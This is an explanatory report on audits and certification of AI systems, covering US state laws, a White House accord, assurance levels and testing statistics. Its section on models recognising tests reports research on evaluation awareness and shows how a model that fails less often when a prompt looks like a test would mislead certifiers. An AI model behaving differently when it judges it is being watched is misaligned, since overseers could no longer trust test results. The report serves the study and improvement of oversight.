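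Flying became safer partly because of better engines, better pilot training and the investigation of past accidents, and no country has kept a similar airline industry without certification for comparison. Still, the record is evidence that certification is more than paperwork, because an aircraft maker has to produce evidence of safety before it can sell a plane, and the regulator can ground the plane if that evidence turns out to be wrong. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the EU and Canada had already acted.

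## Outside auditors for the most capable AI models

No US law gives a regulator the kind of power over frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) that the FAA has over aircraft, which cannot be sold without its approval. But in 2026 Illinois ordered yearly outside audits of the companies that build frontier models, California set rules for AI auditors, and Virginia commissioned a study of whether to license those auditors. Six companies also promised the White House that they would hire an external auditor.

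### What Illinois requires from 2028

Illinois's bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly audit as a significant step beyond the safety and reporting rules that California and New York already had for large AI developers.

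The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to get an audit if it has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An official could check both conditions from the company's records, but neither measures what a model can do, so a company that built equally capable models with fewer operations would not need an audit.

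The auditor checks whether the company meets the Act's requirements, and the main one is a document the company writes itself. From 1 January 2028 it must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The Act counts only three kinds of incident:

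1. The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or assault that would be a crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
3. It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The audit therefore does not cover a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to individual patients.

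The framework must cover ten topics, including safeguards, the security of unreleased models, and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which the Act lets each company set for itself. If one developer promised to release a model only if its safeguards blocked 99% of test requests for help with making a nerve agent, and another promised 80%, the auditor would hold each company to its own figure. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness. But the Illinois frameworks are public, apart from redactions, so critics may be able to compare the two figures. A company that lowers its figure must publish the new version of its framework and a justification within 30 days if the change is material.

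The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Illinois doesn't register or accredit auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether an auditor qualifies. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Act doesn't name any.

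The rules on access are stronger than those for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, whose holder may have withheld its source code. In Illinois the auditor gets all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions make theft harder, but an auditor without notes may struggle to defend a critical finding months later.

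The report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess its internal controls in detail, and describe the audit's methods. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The company can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but normally has to describe and justify what it removed. The two authorities can ask to see the report, subject to the same redactions. The Act exempts unredacted copies from public records requests, which implies that the authorities may come to hold one. Even so, the Attorney General, who enforces the law, may at first know less than the auditor.

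A bad audit report cannot stop a release. If a company violates the law, for example by skipping the audit or breaking its own framework, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Illinois also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement lists owners and contacts and doesn't depend on the audit.

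The audit might still affect a release indirectly. If the developer in the example released a model whose safeguards blocked only 90% of the requests, it would violate its own framework and therefore the law. But the audit happens yearly, regardless of when models are released, so the auditor might discover the violation only after people had been using the model for months. The Act also sets no time limit for finishing an audit.

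### California's rules for auditors and Virginia's study

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two linked bills in September 2026. The enacted texts are in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 creates the status of "independent verification organization" for auditors that California's Government Operations Agency has designated as experts in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors.

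| Question | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit? | Nobody | Nobody, but the rules apply to any audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law |
| Against what? | Each applicant proposes its own metrics and methods | Widely recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist |
| Who may do the work? | The agency designates organisations, but companies may use others | From 2029, only registered auditors |
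| With what access? | The law sets no rule | The law sets no rule, but auditors must report any material gaps |
| What becomes public? | The agency's criteria for designation | The auditor's entry in the register |
| Can a bad result stop a release? | No | No |

Under SB 813, the agency must settle by 1 January 2028 how auditors apply for the status, what qualifies them and when they lose it. It must also convene working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, to advise on standards and criteria, but it doesn't have to write a test for any AI system. CIO Dive, a trade publication, described SB 813 more broadly, as establishing how these organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. An organisation can hold the status without ever auditing a company's compliance with state law.

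Earlier versions of the bill were much closer to certification. In one, private organisations designated by the Attorney General would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer met their requirements. Developers could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injuries. Legislators then weakened this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. By January 2026, the bill would instead have set up a state commission, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

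The final law has no certificate and no commission. If someone sues a developer, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. Developers therefore have less reason to buy an audit, but a lenient auditor also can't protect them from lawsuits by people their models have harmed.

AB 1405 requires auditors to register from 1 January 2029, but it does not require the agency that runs the register to examine their competence first. Each auditor lists the laws it audits under, any accreditations, the standards it follows and the basis for any claims about its accuracy. The agency publishes this information with a notice that California does not endorse the auditor. It can also investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register.

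The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors may not assess their own work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, worked for the client and had material responsibility for the matter under audit. An individual auditor may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but the final law has no waiting period. Licensed accountants can mostly follow their own profession's rules on reporting and independence instead.

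AB 1405 requires auditors to report what they did not assess and what they could not see, which is perhaps its most useful rule. But auditors give this report to the client, and the law does not require the client to publish it.

Virginia has not gone as far. HB 797 would originally have let the state's information technology agency license verification organisations, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, asked legislators to reject what it called a "broad, mandatory" verification regime. The version they passed, reproduced in Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026), does not require verification. It directs a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether a framework for such organisations is feasible, and to examine licensing only if it recommends a framework.

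Supporters still treated the study as a breakthrough. Fathom (2026), the organisation behind California's SB 813, called Virginia the first state to advance its verification framework through legislation. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* suggests legislators could be considering a licensing bill in early 2027. The coalition is not neutral either, since it commented on the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones.

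### The White House accord and its deadlines

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It set no dates. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed some on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

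| What each company has promised | Due |
|---|---|
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

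The companies promise to have an auditor on 1 January, so a breach would be easier to see than a breach of the principles in CEPEJ's charter. But a company can keep this promise by signing a contract, and, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the five commitments specifies an audit standard, what access an auditor should have, or what the company must publish.

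Each company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may have little to audit at first. Hiring the auditor early could help if the auditor reads the draft standards and objects to weak ones, but it could also let a company choose an auditor who is unlikely to object.

The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that misses a deadline breaks its promise to the White House without breaking the law. It may still want to meet the deadlines, because officials were already considering turning the accord into binding regulation when the companies signed it, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Companies that did not sign, such as Microsoft and Amazon, have made no commitments under the accord.

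Making the accord binding could affect how developers comply with Illinois law. The state lets a developer follow a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's own rules, provided the federal document requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The current accord would probably not qualify, because it is voluntary and leaves the audit's terms open. If the federal government made it binding, the companies would have a strong interest in how closely its rules on access and reporting matched those in Illinois.

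### The four AI Assurance Levels

The accord doesn't define "external auditor", so a company could hire someone to read its policies or someone to examine its models and records for months. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published eight months before the accord, proposes distinguishing such audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. It recommends giving auditors more access at higher levels. The kinds of access include the inner workings of models, the training process, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

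Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might do these audits or already assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, the commercial offshoot of Underwriters Laboratories. They stand to benefit from demand for audits, but they also know better than most people what assessors can see today.

To see what each level adds, suppose a developer states that none of the models it uses internally is more dangerous than the ones it sells.

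At **AAL-1**, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can assess mainly the properties of a particular system. The auditor could test a model on sale and report how well its safeguards work, but would largely have to trust the company on the statement about internal models. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for frontier AI in general.

At **AAL-2**, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. In the example, the auditor might compare the computing records with the list of models and ask about a large training run that matches none of them. The auditor could still miss the hidden model if someone had falsified the records. The paper calls for the leading developers to reach this level soon.

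At **AAL-3**, the auditor makes even fewer assumptions and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. The auditor might look for evidence about the computing power that does not come from the company's records. Some deception is still possible, since only the top level rules it out.

At **AAL-4**, the auditor can rule out deception large enough to matter, even if the company is trying to hide it. TÜV Rheinland would have needed something like this to detect the fraud at PIP, as would the EPA at Volkswagen.

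The paper states that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and recommends that companies, governments and philanthropists pay for research and trials. It describes AAL-1, the first level, as the peak of current practice, so most outside assessments fall below it. Most assessors use public information and products that anyone can try. When a developer grants more access, it usually does so through a private contract and can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes.

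At every level, an audit conclusion that was correct at the time can mislead within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. The paper therefore proposes that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they no longer do. It recommends combining periodic deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of what changes fastest. Illinois requires only a yearly review.

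The Illinois law doesn't mention assurance levels. Its rules on access and internal controls would allow an audit at AAL-2, since the auditor may ask for whatever is reasonably necessary and must look beyond any single model. But an auditor could probably also meet the law's wording by reviewing the company's documents and doing a few interviews. The report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, so outsiders might be able to tell which kind of audit was done, depending on the redactions.

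### One state's rules for a national industry

One objection to California's laws is that a single state cannot organise the auditing of a national industry. A verification organisation approved by California would have no special status in Illinois, and an auditor might have to satisfy different rules in each state. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork.

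Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The law firm considers the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois similar enough to amount together to a national standard in practice, because developers will use the same models in those states and everywhere else. This is convincing for the frameworks that developers publish, but less so for audits, because only Illinois requires them.

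Legislators have tried to limit the duplication. Illinois has its rule on federal equivalents, and SB 813 requires California's agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards and, where practicable, to accept reports that companies have commissioned for similar purposes. If the agency does this well, one audit could serve both states. The Illinois auditor's work would then matter more, since a poor audit could be reused in California.

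### Where will the auditors come from?

A shortage of auditors is a more immediate problem. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". The dates support this argument, since Illinois developers must start hiring auditors on 1 January 2028, the day California's criteria for verification organisations are due and a year before California has to open its register. The six signatories of the White House accord have to find auditors within weeks.

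The United Kingdom held back from accrediting AI assurance firms because it thought the market was too immature. Illinois has created demand for auditors without waiting for the market to mature. Supporters can argue that firms will not train auditors until someone has to hire them, and the small market for bias audits in New York City partly supports this. But the quality of those audits was uneven, and measuring selection rates is far easier than judging whether a company can contain a model that helps with weapons.

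Transparency Coalition compares the new auditors to the large accounting firms that audit big companies. Those firms know how to test internal controls, and AB 1405 makes it easy for them to enter the field, but they would need help with the AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that organisations form consortia or subcontract where they lack expertise, and the Illinois law allows for this by accepting experience of contracting with specialists.

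Many of those specialists presumably work, or recently worked, for the developers. A strict waiting period before they can audit a former employer would make audits more independent but leave fewer people to do them. California requires a 12-month wait for people who were responsible for the matter under audit, while Illinois requires no wait and asks auditors to disclose conflicts of interest. Illinois might not need many auditors because there are only a handful of large developers to audit, so a stricter rule would probably still leave enough of them.

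Malackowski and Malackowski note that Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the Illinois law. Companies that expect to be audited presumably believe they can find auditors, which counts against the claim that the law is unworkable. Their support is weaker evidence that the audits will be strict, since each company writes the framework it will have to follow. Their support is also not necessarily an attempt to burden smaller rivals, because the $500 million threshold exempts them.

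### Audits that lag behind the models

Chamber of Progress also objected that Virginia's bill would add complexity without clear evidence that it would better protect consumers or the public. The objection applies more naturally to Illinois, where the audits are compulsory. Nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois law, so neither its supporters nor its critics have results to cite. The published reports should eventually provide some evidence, especially if they reveal problems that the companies had not disclosed.

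Auditing methods may not keep up with AI development. A developer can release several models between yearly audits, and the tests have limits that a longer audit would not remove. *Frontier AI Auditing* says its two highest levels are not yet achievable, so an auditor today could not rule out that a determined company had hidden something important.

Supporters' best reply is that much of what an auditor checks changes slowly. An auditor can establish whether the company ran the tests it had promised, whether anyone had the authority to delay a release, and whether staff who raised concerns got an answer. An auditor who asked similar questions at Boeing might have uncovered the MCAS redesign before the first crash. But these checks would not reveal a fault in the tests themselves. If users later find a way around the safeguards that the developer's nerve-agent test didn't cover, the company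 could have kept every promise in its framework, passed the audit and still released a dangerous model.

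## Which assumptions of product certification hold for AI systems

An auditor can confirm that a developer ran its nerve-agent test, but that is only worth as much as the test. Underwriters Laboratories could put its label on an electric switch after testing samples because five premises held well enough for switches:

1. The certifier knows how people will use the product.
2. The tests measure the property that matters.
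3. The certifier can run enough tests.
4. The product behaves under test as it does in use.
5. The product stays the same after certification.

If all five assumptions hold, a buyer can expect the switch in the wall to perform like the one tested in the laboratory. If any of them fails, the certificate may report the laboratory results accurately and still mislead the buyer. Some AI systems come close to satisfying all five assumptions, while others satisfy hardly any.

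### Known uses

Fibresolve, a program from IMVARIA, analyses CT scans of the chest. The FDA authorised it for one purpose, helping doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, before they use invasive tests such as a biopsy. It takes a scan and gives a yes-or-no answer, so a certifier can list in advance who will use it and on which patients.

Its performance varies within that one use. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, a study with IMVARIA's involvement, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) report that the authorised version detected 55.0% of cases on thin-slice scans of diagnostic quality. It detected 41.0% of cases across all 300 patients, whose scans included thicker slices, and 11.8% among patients whose lungs still worked well. A certificate should therefore state which scans and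 patients it covers. The researchers could check how performance varied because only a limited number of things differ between cases, such as slice thickness, scanner and lung function.

A general assistant has no fixed list of uses. The same chatbot might draft a discharge letter and answer a question about drug doses. The FDA discussed this problem in an August 2026 paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Software testers have traditionally tried a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but the agency wrote that for generative AI the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The use can also shift within one conversation. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a chatbot might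 start with general information and become increasingly directive. For example, a patient who asks what a drug is for could end up with advice to stop taking it.

The remedy is to narrow the scope. A hospital could limit the assistant to summarising reports and block everything else, and the certifier could then test summaries. The certifier would also need to test the block, because an overly strict one makes the product useless. Testers of Changi Airport's chatbot in Singapore counted the questions it refused but should have answered, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025).

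### What a test score measures

A laboratory that overloads a switch and watches for fire measures the hazard itself. Fibresolve's testers could measure its performance almost as directly by comparing its answers with final diagnoses, which surgical tissue supported for 94.7% of patients. Testers of language models often want to measure something less tangible, such as reasoning or harmlessness. They usually rely on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark's construct validity is how well its scores support claims about the ability or property they are meant to represent.

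Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, and narrowed them by keyword and with the help of a language model. Then 29 experts chose the final set and answered the same questions about each benchmark. They found that:

- 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested;
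- fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks;
- 12.3% took their tasks only from data that was easy to obtain;
- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results;
- 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

Using easily obtained data can unintentionally distort a benchmark's scores. For example, when a mathematics exam bans calculators, the examiners choose numbers that are simple to work with. If a benchmark reuses those questions, a good score does not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

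Bean and colleagues also examined GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They judged it generally valid for school mathematics, but thought readers needed more clarity when people use it to test logical reasoning. Models also did markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in their training data, so scores on the original set may overstate their ability.

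When two experts read the same paper for the review, they agreed only moderately, and the sample left out benchmarks that companies had released without going through a conference. The review also covers research benchmarks, and a certifier could write better tests. But a certifier who borrows a published benchmark to save money should first check what it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one way to do this, taken from psychology. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should rise and fall together, in a pattern that distinguishes that ability from others. This check can't catch a fault that all the benchmarks share, such as leaked questions.

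### What testers did in Singapore

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that were using or about to use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers had to be independent of whoever had built or deployed the application, and had to test the whole application, not only the language model inside it. The applications included a hospital's report summariser, a bank's email generator and a tool for screening job candidates. In 12 of the 17 applications, a person was involved before the output took effect.

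Only five of the 17 tests used standard benchmarks, mostly for general risks such as offensive content. A standard benchmark can't show whether a chatbot gives correct answers from a company's own documents. Testers instead wrote their own cases, simulated unusual situations or attacked the system on purpose. Thirteen participants had trouble finding or producing suitable test data.

Choosing the measure was also difficult. The foundation's report gives the example of a score that counts every important fact in a summary equally. A summary of a colonoscopy report that gets the number of polyps wrong may score well and still be useless to a doctor. A "faithfulness" score can mean that the source supports every statement in the summary, or only that the source contradicts none of them. A summariser that invented a follow-up appointment could pass under the second definition.

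The testing firm Softserve found a way to rely less on such scores when it tested an application at Changi General Hospital. The application extracts facts from medical reports and recommends how to monitor the patient. Softserve compared the extracted facts with a doctor's version, then used the medical guideline's decision tree to work out which recommendation those facts implied. This can show whether the application misread the report or misapplied the guideline. The method works because the guideline determines a right answer, so it would not work for tasks without one, such as writing a marketing email.

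The organisers didn't ask to see the results, so the pilot is evidence of how testers work, not of how safe the applications were. No two firms tested the same application to see whether their results would agree. Participants wanted standards that would lead different testers to the same result, which AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* sums up as "same system, two testers = same outcome". The foundation and IMDA turned the pilot into a permanent programme in July 2025. IMDA also drew on the pilot for its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a testing guide that covers five risks but, like the Fraunhofer catalogue, sets no universal pass mark.

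### How many tests are enough

Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred cases. A simple calculation shows how much they could have learned if the application had passed every case.

Let *p* be the share of real uses in which a system fails, and suppose that each test is an independent draw from the same mix of cases as real use. The chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*, so the chance of passing all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The tester wants the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run. By the usual convention, this is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

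(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* tests without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The last column of the table applies this bound to a system with a million uses a day.

| Tests, all passed | Failure rate is below about | Failures a day the tests cannot rule out |
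|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true failure rate could be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the tests alone would not show this. A hundred failures a day might be tolerable if they are clumsy sentences, but a hundred wrong drug doses a day would be more than 36,000 a year.

People easily underestimate how many prompts it takes to catch a rare failure. If a system fails on 0.01% of prompts, a tester needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and about 92,000 for a 99.99% chance. In a guest article for the Singapore report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI wrote that about 10,000 prompts are enough for 99.99% confidence, but that many give only about a 63% chance.

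If the system fails once during testing, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester needs some 47,000 tests to support the same claim of 1 in 10,000. Good systems will sometimes need these extra tests. A system that fails only once in 100,000 uses, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests.

The assumptions behind the formula are also hard to satisfy. Suppose a tester writes 300 scenarios and has a language model rephrase each one 100 times. That makes 30,000 prompts, but if the system handles all versions of a scenario equally well or badly, the tester has in effect run only 300 tests. If the system passes them all, the tester can claim only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 100. The mix of cases matters as much. If one user in 1,000 mentions an overdose, 30,000 randomly chosen conversations will include about 30 overdoses.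 Even if the system handles all 30 correctly, it could still be failing in nearly one overdose in ten. The certifier can test overdoses separately. It can also attack the system to find faults faster, but the share of attacks that succeed doesn't measure how often the system fails in ordinary use.

Marking the answers also takes time. At one minute each, a person would need 500 hours to mark 30,000 answers, whereas many of the Singapore tests took 50 to 100 hours in total. Most testers therefore used a second language model as a judge, and many had people check some of its marks. If the judge detects only a share *c* of the failures, the bound rises to 3/(*cn*), so a judge that misses half of them doubles the number of tests needed for the same bound.

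Makers of switches avoid these numbers by relying on physics. A switch that survives twice its normal current will almost certainly survive the normal current, so one severe test covers many mild ones. This reasoning is weaker for language models, because a small change in the wording of a question can change the answer. The makers of Fibresolve avoid these numbers by claiming little for it. The targets in its study were a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, which 300 patients were enough to check. Such modest targets are acceptable only because the program is an aid and a doctor makes the diagnosis.

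Human review can reduce the testing needed for other systems too. If reviewers catch nine errors in ten, the software can fail once in 1,000 uses and still cause harm only once in 10,000. Supporting a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes 3,000 tests without a failure, instead of the 30,000 needed to support one in 10,000 without review. This works only if someone has measured how many errors the reviewers catch, and if the reviewers stay attentive when almost every answer they see is correct.

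A developer can also collect evidence from real use. In a shadow deployment, the system runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output, so the developer can test it on the real mix of cases without putting patients at risk. In a staged release, the developer first gives the system to a few users. If a system would have a million uses a day and fails once in 10,000 uses, releasing it to 1% of users for three days produces 30,000 uses and about three failures, compared with about 300 failures in a full release over the same period. Both methods depend on someone checking the output, because an unnoticed failure counts as a success.

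The FDA asked in its discussion paper whether it could accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that this will be easy. The agency has suggested such trades before, but in Lenz's experience has been reluctant to make them. Lenz also notes that the discussion paper leaves out how a manufacturer should set the acceptance criteria. Without them, the monitors would not know which results warrant taking a device off the market.

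### When a model recognises a test

More tests cannot help if the system behaves differently during them. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test, but a language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. It can do so because test questions are often tidier than real ones or describe suspiciously convenient opportunities to misbehave.

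*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises research from 2025 in which leading models, when asked, could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. It also reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute asked two Anthropic models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and the later Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of cases in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A tester who only searched the transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised evaluations less often.

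*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the classifier could tell which was which more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models' internal activity contains information that distinguishes test prompts from ordinary ones, but not that this information affects what the models do.

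The evidence on how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that artificially strengthening or weakening this recognition changed behaviour on safety questions, but the size and even the direction of the change differed between models. Models that mention being tested also tend to behave more safely. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. Some apparent recognition may be only a reaction to the format of a prompt.

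A certificate could be misleading even if a model only occasionally behaves differently during tests. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 real uses but only once in 100,000 when the prompt looks like a test. A certifier who ran 30,000 obvious tests would probably see no failures and report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, when the real rate is 1 in 1,000. Running 300,000 more tests of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

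Test prompts copied from real use, with permission and without names, are harder for a system to recognise as tests. Shadow deployment is better still, because the inputs are real. The certifier can compare the failure rates in shadow use and in the laboratory, and a large gap is a reason to distrust the laboratory result. A developer can't use this method for the rarest and worst cases, such as a request for help with a weapon, because too few of them will occur.

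Fibresolve is much less exposed to this problem because its test scans came from ordinary patients. But the scans dated from 2005 to 2018, and 85.7% of the patients were white, so a hospital with newer scanners or a different population should check the results on its own patients.

### Certifying something that changes

Certification of a product such as a wall switch assumes that the product won't change after it is evaluated. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that American rules for medical devices rest on a similar assumption. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, expects it to stay largely the same, and generally asks for a new submission when the maker needs to change it.

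To make room for software that improves, the FDA developed the "predetermined change control plan". As set out in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker includes three things in its original application:

- the changes it plans to make;
- the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them;
- an assessment of their effects.

If the FDA authorises a device together with a plan for changing it, the maker can make the planned changes without applying again. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that the provider planned in its original assessment. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, such a plan doesn't allow the device to keep learning unsupervised or acquire new uses, or the maker to swap the model freely.

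IMVARIA used such a plan for Fibresolve. The first version analyzed only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version if these are missing. The plan required the new version to meet the same minimum sensitivity and specificity as the old one. The new version also had to be "non-inferior", meaning the data had to rule out a loss of ten percentage points or more.

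Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. These differences were small enough to be due to chance, but the new version passed because it only had to show that it was not much worse. The ten-point margin is generous for a program whose sensitivity started at 41.0%, since losing ten points would mean missing about a quarter of the cases it used to catch. Small losses could also add up if each version were compared only with the one before, so the maker should always compare updates with the version that the FDA originally authorised. The maker will eventually need new patients too, because repeatedly choosing updates by their results on the same 300 people may produce a program that works better on them than on other patients.

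Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that researchers found a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for only 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. The researchers called this a missed opportunity and suspected unidentified barriers. Some makers may not intend to change their product. *AEGIS* notes that AI devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation, so most of them satisfy the assumption that a product stays the same after certification.

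A locked program can still get worse if its surroundings change, for instance when a hospital buys new scanners. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline, because a decline is not a reportable event. Monitors therefore have to look for declines. The FDA's discussion paper suggests repeating the benchmarks periodically and having clinicians review samples of the output. By the 3/*n* rule, if a clinician checks 60 random answers a month and finds no errors, the hospital knows only that the error rate that month was probably below 5%. If the certificate has an expiry date, someone must gather better evidence before renewing it.

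Changes by suppliers are harder to control. A company may build its medical chatbot on another firm's language model, and that firm may update the model without the company's consent. The FDA asked for comments on how device makers should detect and assess such changes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. A contract could guarantee access to one fixed version of the model for the life of the certificate. The certificate could also name that version and lapse if the supplier withdraws it. The device maker would then have to retest the chatbot before moving to a new model, even one that is better in most respects.

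### Which systems certifiers can treat like products

The table compares three systems. The last column gives the remedy that does most to repair each premise.

| Premise | Lung-scan reader | Report summariser built on a language model | General assistant | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known uses | Yes, one disease and one type of scan | Yes, if it refuses other tasks | No | Narrow scope |
| Tests measure what matters | Largely, because doctors establish a final diagnosis | For facts, but less so for overall quality | Only for particular tasks | Tests built for the actual use |
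| Enough tests | Yes, for the modest accuracy it claims | Yes, if a person checks each summary | Not for rare, serious failures | Staged release and monitoring |
| Same behaviour under test | Mostly, if the test scans resemble the hospital's own | Uncertain | Uncertain | Shadow deployment on real cases |
| No change afterwards | Yes, or only under an approved plan | Only if the supplier keeps the model fixed | Rarely | Certificates tied to a version, with an expiry date |

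Certifiers can treat the scan reader much like an ordinary product today. The same goes for other systems with one task, a checkable answer, a fixed version and errors common enough to count, such as software that reads number plates, sorts screws or triages head scans.

The summariser can receive a more limited certificate. The certificate would specify the type of report, the version of the language model and the person who has to check each summary, and it would lapse if any of these changed. A hospital that stopped checking the summaries would no longer have a certified system, even if the software stayed the same.

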